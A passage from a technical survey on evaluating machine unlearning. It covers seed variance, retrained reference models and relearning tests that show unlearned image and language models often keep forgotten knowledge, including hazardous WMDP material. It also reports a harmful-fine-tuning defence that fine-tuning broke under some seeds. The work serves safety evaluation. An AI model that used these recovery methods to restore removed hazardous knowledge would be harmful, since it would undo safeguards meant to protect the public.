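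With the original code, SSD's accuracy on a forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between training seeds. Its accuracy on the retained classes varied by about 11 points between training seeds and 6 between unlearning seeds. Lanyon and colleagues write that the correction made the methods more stable across training seeds, which is true of accuracy on the retained classes, but for SSD on a forgotten whole class the variation rose from 0.3 to 21 points. They kept the old settings and say that the corrected version still needs tuning, so some of SSD's instability may come from settings that suited the old code.

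Training twice with the same seed doesn't always give the same result. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. Lanyon and colleagues seeded the random number generators but did not force the processor to use deterministic calculations, so two runs with the same seed could still have produced slightly different networks. A tester can measure this variation by repeating a run with every seed unchanged.

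### From accuracy to relearn time

Lanyon and colleagues measured accuracy, not relearn time. The decomposition works for any measurement with a finite variance, but the share of the variance in relearn time that comes from each seed would have to be measured separately. A training seed that leaves SSD at 40% accuracy on the forgotten class instead of 0% would probably also shorten the relearn time, but two models at 0% could still relearn at very different speeds.

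No published study seems to have repeated a relearn-time test over enough training seeds to estimate the two variances. Tang and Khanna came closest by measuring recovery area with three seeds, but all of their runs started from the same original model.

Some confidence intervals measure how much a score depends on which questions the test contained, not how much it depends on the training seed. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) used one training seed and calculated its intervals by resampling the test examples. Such an interval can be very narrow even if another training seed would have given a completely different score, and the paper rightly does not present it as variation between seeds.

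Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on TOFU with five training seeds, applied several unlearning methods once to each model, and measured utility and forget quality. For gradient ascent and some other methods, the results covered nearly the full range of both scores. Because each method was run only once per model, the effects of the training seed and the unlearning seed can't be separated. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one, and p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no difference to find. Forget quality could therefore vary widely even if unlearning had worked every time, but this doesn't explain the wide range of utility.

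### How many seeds, and which ones

To get a 95% confidence interval no wider than w, the tester needs about

I = (3.92 / w)² · (σ²_train + σ²_runs / J)

training seeds, because the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average. In the worked example, an interval of plus or minus 2 steps has w = 4, which takes 67 training seeds with one run each. Halving the width takes four times as many. On the same basis, Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring accuracy on a forgotten whole class to within 1 point either way takes 12 training seeds for Bad Teacher, 184 for UNSIR and 1,749 for SSD. Few laboratories would train 1,749 networks to evaluate one method, but detecting a large difference doesn't require such a narrow interval.

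For a given amount of computation, the best number of runs per training seed is

J = √[(σ²_runs / σ²_train) · (c_train / c_run)],

rounded up, where c_train is the cost of training an original model and c_run the cost of one run of unlearning and testing. If training takes 100 minutes and a run takes 4, the variances in the worked example give J = √(0.04 · 25) = 1. The tester should do one run per model and spend everything else on new training seeds. If the two variances were equal, the answer would be 5.

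A relearning test has one more level, since the tester can relearn the same unlearned model several times. With K relearning runs for each unlearned model, the variance of the average is

σ²_train / I + σ²_unlearn / (I · J) + σ²_relearn / (I · J · K).

Repeating only the relearning reduces only the last term. This often takes the least compute, but even many repeats cannot show how much the result depends on the original model or the unlearning run.

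Which seeds to vary also depends on the claim. Someone who says that an unlearning method works in general has to test it on several original models and several forget sets. A company that has to delete particular records from a model already in use has only one original model and one forget set, so it doesn't need to vary the original model's training seed. It still needs several relearning seeds and several retrained references for comparison. If it plans to release the model from one unlearning run, it should test that model, because an average over unlearning seeds could hide a bad run.

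### Seeds for the retrained reference

Comparing unlearned models with a single retrained reference can give the wrong result, even if the tester uses many unlearned models. Suppose each of the three average relearn times in the worked example has a corresponding reference trained with the same seeds.

| Training seed | Unlearned model | Retrained reference | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
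| 1 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 22 | 31 | 9 |
| 3 | 32 | 39 | 7 |

With every seed, the unlearned model relearns the data 7 to 9 steps sooner than the reference model for that seed, which is consistent evidence that some information remains. If the tester had trained only the first reference, the unlearned models from seeds 2 and 3 would have seemed to relearn more slowly than a model that had never seen the data.

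*RULER* uses this pairing to compare models' internal features. The original and the reference start from the same random weights so that differences between them come mainly from unlearning. In its main experiments, the models also train on all the data at once, so there are no batches to shuffle. Pairing probably helps less in ordinary training, because removing the forget set changes the batches and the two networks can diverge from the first few steps. Pairing also doesn't replace measuring how much the references vary among themselves, since an unlearned model need not match the reference that shares its seed.

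Seeds control different things in different studies, so variation across seeds is hard to interpret unless the paper says what they changed. In *Unmerge* (2026), the seed sets only the initial weights, and the data order stays the same. When the networks started from random weights, each of the three seeds had its own retrained reference, and SALUN's score had a standard deviation of about 0.04. When they started from a fixed pretrained network, all the seeds shared one reference, and the standard deviation fell to 0.003. Pretraining may have made SALUN more stable, but the second setup also removed most of the randomness present in the first.

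### Seeds and tuning in a large benchmark

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, compared 18 unlearning methods on nine combinations of image dataset and network. For each combination, they trained ten original models with different seeds and averaged each method's results over them. They also tuned each method equally, with 300 trial runs per combination before the ten final runs. The main comparison therefore produced 50,220 unlearned models, and they report more than 100,000 for the whole study.

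They sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups for each combination. Plain fine-tuning, which many papers treat as a weak baseline, was in the best group in eight of the nine combinations when they compared its accuracy with the retrained reference's. It did less well against membership inference. SCRUB was in the best group four times, the average group three times and the worst group once, and it failed once. A researcher who tested SCRUB on only one combination could have placed it in any of the three groups or seen it fail.

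A method counted as failed unless it produced a usable model from every one of the ten original models. The caption to the rankings gives a looser rule, under which a method fails only if it produces no usable model at all. The stricter rule makes sense for anyone who has to unlearn from a model they already have and can't switch to a seed on which the method works. Under either rule, noise based on the Fisher information, which led to slow relearning in the 2020 experiment by Golatkar and colleagues, failed in all nine combinations.

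Cadet and colleagues did not measure relearn time. Relearning each of their final models once would take 1,620 runs, and trying five learning rates would take 8,100, not counting any references. This may be one reason relearning tests usually use so few seeds.

### The order of earlier training

The training seed sets the order of examples within a training run. Developers also train language models in stages, each on different data, and the order of those stages can affect unlearning much more than shuffling examples would. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last, kept the other three stages in the same order, and then ran the same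 unlearning procedure on the refusals.

The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one epoch of gradient ascent. A larger number means faster forgetting.

| Position of the forget set | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

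All four versions of each model had trained on the same data, yet the versions that had only just learned the refusals forgot much more slowly. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect and report it in all but one of their 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. Their results table shows two exceptions, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. Some versions made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps, so the difference could not have been predicted from the original models' outputs.

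Most of these results come from a single seed, because fine-tuning the largest models through all four stages took about a day on four high-end processors. The experiment on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model was repeated with four seeds. The 95% confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps, then widened steadily as small differences between runs grew.

For linear models, gradient ascent on the forget set provably drives two models with different training orders apart exponentially, so they can't both end up close to the same retrained model. For example, with one weight w and the loss (w − a)², gradient ascent at learning rate η adds 2η(w − a) to the weight, so each step multiplies the gap between the two models by 1 + 2η. If η = 0.05, the gap grows by 10% per step and is about ten times as wide after 24 steps. The proof does not cover methods that also use the retain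 set.

The same example suggests that relearn times may be less sensitive than outputs. Suppose one model starts unlearning at a distance of 1 from a and the other at 2. After 24 steps they are about 10 and 20 away, so their outputs differ far more than before, but the second is still twice as far away as the first. If relearning multiplies each distance by 0.9 per step, the further model needs ln(2) / −ln(0.9) = 6.6 extra steps to reach any given loss, however many unlearning steps came before. Real networks aren't linear, and nobody seems to have measured relearn times for models with different training orders.

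Training order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer made another wording less likely. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on three responses to each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders. Two of the responses were different wordings of the same answer, and they then unlearned one of those wordings. The targeted wording became less likely in all six orders, but the other wording did so only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. A relearning test on only the targeted wording could miss this difference, so it would help to score the other wording too.

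### A defence that depended on the seed

The clearest published case of a seed changing a recovery time is in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which tested a defence related to unlearning. The defence pushes a chat model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, to make the model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the undefended model scored above 0.7 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 in most tests. The defended model never scored above 0.13.

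Those results used a single seed, 42. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues describe what happened with others at the highest learning rate in their main comparison. With seed 7, one epoch of fine-tuning defeated the defence. With seed 42 it survived one epoch but not two, and with seed 17 it held for three. They write that they did not report averages over seeds because the method was so sensitive, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. (The appendix also says that the seeds "were cherry-picked", which looks like a slip for "were not", since they state elsewhere that they picked 42 at random and did not optimise it.)

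These results can be read as recovery times that range from one epoch or less to at least three when only the seed changes. Rosati and colleagues do not say whether the seed affected the defence, the fine-tuning or both. All the runs started from the same published chat model, so the range does not include any effect of the seed used to train that model.

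## Relearning tests on language models

A retrained reference is very hard to get for a large language model. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Making a reference would mean removing the forget set from that collection and repeating pretraining, which Deeb and Roger (2024) call impractical in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

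The forget set is also hard to define. Thousands of documents may mention that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and nobody can list them all. Researchers therefore usually unlearn a sample of texts or questions that represents the knowledge they want to remove.

Relearning is also harder to interpret. Training a model on the sentence "The World Health Organization dates from 1948" gives it the answer, so a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model had retained the date. Deeb and Roger point out that without a baseline model that had never learned the date, nobody can tell whether the knowledge was hidden or the model learned it again.

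Researchers compensate for the missing reference either by teaching a model invented facts, so that retraining takes little compute, or by having the model relearn some facts and testing it on others.

### Invented facts

TOFU, the benchmark behind many of the results above, uses facts that no pretrained model can have learned. It has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all 4,000 pairs to make the original model, and fine-tune another copy on only the retained authors to make the reference. The usual forget sets cover 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors. Only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, so a reference takes little computation. *OpenUnlearning* offers trained TOFU models in three sizes and reports a turnaround of about 15 minutes for an experiment with the smallest.

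The two models share their pretraining, so the comparison covers only what fine-tuning added. Fine-tuned facts may also be easier to remove than pretrained ones. Each fact appears in a few fixed wordings in TOFU, while a fact in pretraining data may appear in hundreds of different sentences.

### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger tested facts from pretraining without using a reference for comparison. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, applied unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They then retrained the model on T and tested it on V. If the model can answer questions about V again, it can't have learned the answers from T, so they must still have been in the weights.

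They define removal with mutual information, which measures how much one unknown quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the right answer to a question, θ the original model's weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

This means that if the right answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from chance. Accuracy on V gives a lower limit on this quantity. Suppose that two answers are equally likely in advance and that someone can use the weights to pick the right one 90% of the time. The weights must then hold at least

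1 + 0.9 · log₂(0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1) = 0.53 bits

out of a possible 1. Low accuracy doesn't give an upper limit, because a better way of retraining might have recovered more.

The main experiments, run in 2024, used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets tested knowledge from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, general knowledge from the MMLU benchmark, and a version of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with overlapping questions removed. The fourth used random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each set had five parts of 157 questions. They retrained the model on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with a different part held out. They tried six learning rates for six epochs each and kept the best result.

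Their score, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested RMU, gradient difference (GradDiff) and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. With RMU on the historical events, accuracy on the forgotten facts remained high after retraining even when stronger unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

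The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options. If the original model gets 60% right and the unlearned model gets 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. Counting only accuracy above 25%, the unlearned model has still recovered 28 of a possible 35 points, or 80%.

RMU again had a high recovery rate on the invented birthdays, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. The recovery rate is divided by the original model's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so a model that had forgotten everything could have a rate of 31% or more. A rate below 35% is therefore close to complete forgetting, as far as this test can detect.

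The control's score was slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it was the best of many results. On two held-out parts with 314 questions in total, guessing has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best of 36 attempts could easily reach 30%. The same control isn't possible for the pretrained facts, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 that never learned the dates of twentieth-century events.

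Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts make unlearning look better than it is. They fine-tuned on only one dataset, the invented birthdays, so the difference could also come from something particular to that dataset.

They also checked that retraining could recover knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, which left the stored birthdays untouched. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for unlearning and was 82% on a retained set. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back to 83%. This is good evidence that the test can detect hidden knowledge, even when unlearning hides only some of the birthdays.

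The test could still miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact separately, since restoring the facts in T might then not restore those in V. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks helps with others.

### Recovery from small or loosely related data

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how little training data a model needs to recover forgotten text. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten TOFU authors, then trained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author. When unlearning had been brief, the model succeeded in more than 70% of attempts to name the authors' other books.

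To check that the relearning data didn't contain the answers, they trained a fresh copy of Phi-1.5 only on those data. The table compares its success rate with that of a model after 30 steps of unlearning.

| Relearning steps | 15 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearned model | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

With ten authors, each author probably accounts for 10 percentage points, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the fresh model never produced a missing title, and invented titles are almost impossible to guess, so the unlearned model must have kept some of them.

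One model's success rate fell after 30 steps because it began to copy the relearning data. When asked for other books by the author of "Promise by the Seine", it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", after 30 steps, but answered "Promise by the River Algiers" after 48. Testing only at the end of the run would have missed the recovery.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and then trained the model on general facts about three of the characters. None of these facts contained text from the excerpt. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 short passages and compared its continuations with the book using ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts.

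| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| KL minimisation | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The original model scored 0.84, so gradient ascent and NPO had left most of the excerpt recoverable. Long passages of a novel are hard to reproduce by chance, so this result is convincing even without a retrained model for comparison.

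The WMDP results are harder to interpret. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent lowered the average from 5.92 to 1.27, and training on related general text raised it to 6.2. The final score is above the original model's, so relearning may have changed how the model answers as well as what it can recall. The results also lack a comparison with a model without the knowledge, which would show what score general fluency can earn.

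Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each word of a forgotten text less likely but leaves the associations between the words in place. They tested this with lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a varying number of times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" follow. The table shows how often the model produced the pair again.

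| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The more often the names had appeared together, the more easily one brought back the other. This fits the explanation, but the experiment used only one artificial pair.

They also varied the relearning text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so only 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish, so the name alone was not enough. Lists of English women's names, which looked like the forgotten lists but did not include "Anthony", helped a little, bringing the pair back 20% of the time.

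### Topic or wording

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar wording explains much of the recovery that earlier work attributed to a shared topic. They began with BLUR, a 2025 benchmark from a team that shared members with Hu and colleagues' team. BLUR sorts relearning data by how closely its topic matches the forgotten knowledge, and models recovered most after training on the closest match. But the datasets differed in size and each model trained for one epoch, so the larger datasets gave more training steps.

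Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same number of steps for every dataset and took the highest score reached during those steps. Text on the closest topic then lost most of its advantage. For questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text raised the score about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of wording. After making a Llama 2 model forget ten authors, they tested whether it could answer questions asking for each author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and the other contained full-name questions worded the same way about authors in the retain set.

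They measured similarity of wording by counting the fewest single-character changes d that turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text).

"Cat" and "cart" have a similarity of 0.75, because turning one into the other takes one change and the longer word has four letters. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the forgotten authors.

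Training on the similarly worded questions restored more names than training on the questions about the forgotten authors, with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, training on the questions about the forgotten authors recovered no names, even though those questions contain the names the model had to produce. A few steps on the similarly worded questions did restore names. When Yoon and colleagues trained a retrained reference model on either set, it never gave a correct name in 47 steps, so the names that came back must have survived unlearning.

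They explain the result by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows. The probability of the whole answer is

p(answer) = p(template) · p(name after the template).

Suppose the template and the name both start at a probability of 0.9, and unlearning reduces the template's to 0.001 but the name's only to 0.5. The answer's probability falls from 0.81 to 0.0005, so the model appears to have forgotten it. Training on other authors' names can restore the template to 0.9, which raises the probability of the forgotten answer to 0.45 without teaching the model anything about the author it names. The measured losses fit this account, since the average loss rose more on the template than on the name during unlearning.

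Yoon and colleagues tried a remedy based on this explanation. Before unlearning, they had another language model reword the forget set in many ways, which left no common template to suppress. Template and name then became unlikely at about the same rate, and after 50 steps of unlearning, no names came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. However, it forgot the names in fewer steps than the comparison model, so by step 50 it had gone further past the point of forgetting. Comparing the two models when they had forgotten equally well would show how much of the benefit comes from the varied wording itself.

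Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment can't separate the two explanations, because its relearning data shared both the authors and the question format with the test. The corrected BLUR results are only weak evidence for wording, because the similarity scores hardly differ, ranging from 0.18 to 0.23 across all datasets, including the Latin filler. On all three of BLUR's benchmarks, the data closest in topic were also closest in wording.

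The TOFU comparison is much stronger, but its similarly worded questions came from the retain set. The original model had already been trained on that set, so training on these questions may have repaired general damage from unlearning. Relearning with differently worded questions about retained authors would test this. Yoon and colleagues also ran a version with Harry Potter trivia, in which the similarly worded questions were about characters from other fiction, and they report that similar wording triggered recovery across benchmarks.

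Both explanations could be partly right. The "Anthony Mark" experiment shows that a strong association can bring back one word through another, and its failure with Japanese text suggests that the surrounding format also matters.

Deeb and Roger's T and V questions had the same multiple-choice format, which may be why retraining on T worked so well. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, because a shared format can't supply the year of a particular event. But if the relearning data are worded differently from the test questions, a model may fail to recover answers it still holds. A tester should therefore include relearning data in the same form as the test.

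Yoon and colleagues also report that models recovered faster with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, than with full fine-tuning, which trains all the model's weights. They used a learning rate 50 times higher for LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of training is more effective.

### Scoring the measurements themselves

The result of a relearning test can depend on how the tester measures knowledge. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions but could not get it to complete sentences. *OpenUnlearning* therefore uses relearning to rate the measures of knowledge themselves. Its score is based on whether a measure that shows successful unlearning still does so after the model trains on the forget set again.

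Let m be the value of the measure, where a higher value means more remaining knowledge. The score for an unlearned model is

r = (m_ref,before − m_ref,after) / (m_unl,before − m_unl,after),  R = min(r, 1).

Both differences are normally negative, so r is the reference's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain. If relearning raises the reference from 0.35 to 0.55 and the unlearned model from 0.35 to 0.75, R is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. A model that gains no more than the reference has an R of 1.

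The team took about 400 unlearned versions of the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2, made with eight methods. For each measure, they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and that the measure classed as unlearned. They then trained these models for one epoch on the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget set. ROUGE scored 0.48 because many models it classed as unlearned regained the answers faster than the reference.

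The 0.48 is a rating of ROUGE, not the share of knowledge that an unlearning method removed. It also isn't the ratio of the average gains, because R is capped at 1. Two models with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 have an average r of 1 but an average R of 0.75.

The next table adds faithfulness, which is the chance that the measure gives a higher value to a model trained on the forgotten facts than to one that wasn't. A faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

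| Measure | Faithfulness | Relearning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |

In *OpenUnlearning*, the probability of a reworded answer has the best relearning score but the worst faithfulness. A measure that responds only weakly to knowledge may also change little during relearning, so the relearning score means little on its own. The paper combines it with faithfulness and with a test that stores the weights at lower precision, and extraction strength scores best overall.

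R is also lower for models that start below the reference. If relearning raises the reference from 0.35 to 0.55 and an unlearned model from 0.10 to 0.55, R is 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.44, even though the unlearned model never overtook the reference. The unlearned model may have kept the answers, or it may have recovered from damage that made its first answers worse than a guess. Reporting the values before and after relearning alongside R would help distinguish these cases.

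### Curves with a flat reference

*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the extraction strength of TOFU models during relearning. Each model first unlearned 10% of the dataset, or 400 questions, and then trained on a random 40 of them. Extraction strength stayed low throughout for the model trained only on the retain set.

The reference's flat curve shows that training on 40 questions taught it almost nothing about the rest of the forget set, so a large rise in another model comes mainly from knowledge that model had kept. In Chen and colleagues' ten-epoch test, the reference itself rose steeply, so new learning accounted for much more of each curve. If the score covers all 400 questions, though, learning those 40 perfectly could still raise it by up to 0.1.

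Choi and colleagues tested a different way to update the weights during unlearning. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, while their method computes the step for a whole weight matrix at once. It writes the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the gradient's strength in each of several perpendicular directions, and moves the weights along −UVᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength. Computing this exactly would take too long, so in the relearning test they used SOAP, an optimiser that approximates it.

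One comparison of the optimisers SOAP and AdamW covered three unlearning methods: gradient difference, NPO and RMU. With each method, the models unlearned with SOAP finished relearning with lower extraction strength than those unlearned with AdamW. RMU rebounded more sharply with AdamW. NPO finished lowest with either optimiser, and with SOAP it stayed close to the reference throughout.

Models unlearned with matrix-based updates tended to begin relearning from a slightly lower extraction strength, which may explain a little of the difference. Across 18 combinations of model, forget set and unlearning method, extraction strength after unlearning averaged 0.069 for the matrix-based updates and 0.090 for the others, compared with 0.064 for the reference.

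NPO's nearly flat curve with SOAP is one of the better unlearning results on TOFU, because the model behaved like the reference both before and during relearning. But TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, and two of the three methods that Deeb and Roger tested also did well on fine-tuned facts but failed on facts from pretraining. Applying their test on historical events to the same NPO model would show whether its resistance to relearning extends to pretrained knowledge.

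## What fast or slow relearning shows

A model may relearn the forget set quickly because it kept information about that set, because it learned useful features from the retain set, or because the relearning data contains the answers. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because unlearning may have removed the information, damaged the whole network, or left the information in weights that training can hardly move.

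### When the retain set is enough

A network can learn a lot from retained data about examples it has never seen. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tried to make a ResNet-18 network forget 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training photographs of aeroplanes. When the 500 were typical aeroplanes or chosen at random, a network retrained without them still recognised nearly all of them. If an unlearned model recovers quickly on a forget set like this, it may be using only what it learned from the other 4,500 aeroplanes.

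They therefore focused on atypical photographs, which networks often misclassify unless trained on them. The retrained reference recognised slightly under half of these, which left a gap of about 50 percentage points where residual information could show up. The results don't show how well the same methods remove typical photographs.

### Recovery from the retain set alone

Relearning tests usually train the model on at least some of the forgotten examples. Siddiqui and colleagues also ran a version with none, training each unlearned network for ten epochs on the retain set alone. The unlearning methods were SCRUB, random labels and circuit breakers, a method that pushes the network's features for the forget set away from the original ones. These methods had lowered accuracy on the atypical aeroplanes to around 50%, close to the reference. Training on the retain set raised it to nearly 100%,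 while the reference stayed at about 50% after the same extra training.

This is the strongest evidence so far that unlearned models keep residual information, because the relearning data contain none of the forgotten photographs or their labels. The data may still contain hints, such as other odd-looking aeroplanes, but the reference model trained on the same photographs, first from scratch and then again during the test, so its score already includes anything a model can learn from them. The unlearned networks got about 250 more of the 500 forgotten photographs right than the reference did, and the information for that must have been in their weights.

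General repair doesn't explain the result either, because a repaired network that had forgotten the photographs should score about as well as the reference. The networks might also have started labelling too many images "aeroplane", which would raise accuracy on a forget set containing only aeroplanes. Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the test with 500 atypical photographs from all ten classes. For many methods, accuracy again recovered to nearly 100%, while the reference's accuracy stayed low.

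A likely explanation is that the original weights fitted the retain set very well and unlearning moved them only a short distance. More training on the retain set then pulls the weights back towards their original values, and the forgotten answers return. An experiment with SCRUB fits this account: the network recovered less when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with CIFAR-10's test images, which it had never trained on.

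The table shows two of the methods that resisted better, with accuracies in per cent. One fine-tunes the network on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The other adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget set, before relearning | Forget set, after retain-set training | Test set, after retain-set training |
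| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay | 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

After 100 epochs of weight decay, the network's accuracy was below the reference's, so an accuracy check would not have revealed a problem. Training on the retain set then raised it well above the reference's. The noise method came closer to the reference but lowered test accuracy by about three points. Part of its recovery was probably repair of that loss, since test accuracy also rose by 3.7 points during the same training.

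A simple membership-inference attack also failed to detect the problem. Its accuracy was 51.6% on the SCRUB network and 52.2% on the reference, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the SCRUB network could recover almost everything.

The evidence is weaker on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. SCRUB left accuracy on the forget set at 85.7%, compared with 67.5% for the reference, so it had not hidden the information well to begin with. Training on the retain set then raised SCRUB's accuracy to 93.4% and lowered the reference's to 63.5%. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once because they considered the differences already large. Chance is unlikely to produce a 50-point gap, but it could account for some of the smaller differences in the table.

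### Information supplied by the test

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a model can learn during a test what the test is supposed to detect. They generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU and so could not have known anything about these people beforehand.

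Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions share accidental patterns. If the right answer tended to be the longest option, for example, a model could learn to pick the longest option without knowing any facts. Each author also has ten questions, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, some training questions may have contained clues to the held-out ones.

An unlearned model that improved for these reasons would seem to have remembered the facts. A model that never had the knowledge can also serve as a control here. Suppose the control's score rises from 30% to 42% during relearning, and the unlearned model's rises from 30% to 70%. The data then explain about 12 points of the unlearned model's 40-point gain, but not the other 28. This estimate is approximate because the two models may learn from the same data at different speeds.

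The objection that the relearning data itself teaches the answers is much stronger against tests without a matched reference model. In Siddiqui and colleagues' main experiment, the reference model gained almost nothing. When Hu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Phi-1.5 on their relearning data, it never produced a forgotten book title. Deeb and Roger also limited what the data could teach by testing on facts that don't help in guessing one another. Shared patterns in the questions could still help, so a reference model is useful here too.

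Knowledge from pretraining has no reference to compare against, but using a very small relearning set makes it less likely that the model is learning the answers anew. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier test of an RMU model on the biology questions in WMDP. Training on five retained examples raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Those examples covered other material, so they are unlikely to have contained the answers to hundreds of questions.

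Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test can add to the model. Their rough measure counts bits. A prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about

100 · log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits,

while they estimate that answering 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. A prompt of that length could therefore in principle contain the answers. But this is a limit on capacity, and most text is about something else. By the same count, 40 training questions of 50 tokens each can hold about 30,000 bits, even if they contain no useful hints at all. The improvement of a matched reference is a better measure, because it shows how much a model actually learns from the data.

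Their data-format experiment shows how a test can also miss information that a model still has. They used NPO to unlearn the WMDP biology material in multiple-choice form in one model, and RMU to unlearn it as running text in another. They then trained each model on retained material in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who chose the other format could have mistaken slow recovery for forgetting.

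The scoring method also affected the result. After relearning, the models chose the letter of the right answer about as often as the original model did. When Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, the models did not recover in the same way, especially the NPO model. Feng and colleagues conclude that the tests are inconclusive, but the letter result deserves more weight. A model can't choose the right letter as often as the original did without knowing the answers, unless the questions give them away. The poor result on full text may only mean that the model still has trouble producing answers it can recognise.

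### Slow relearning in damaged models

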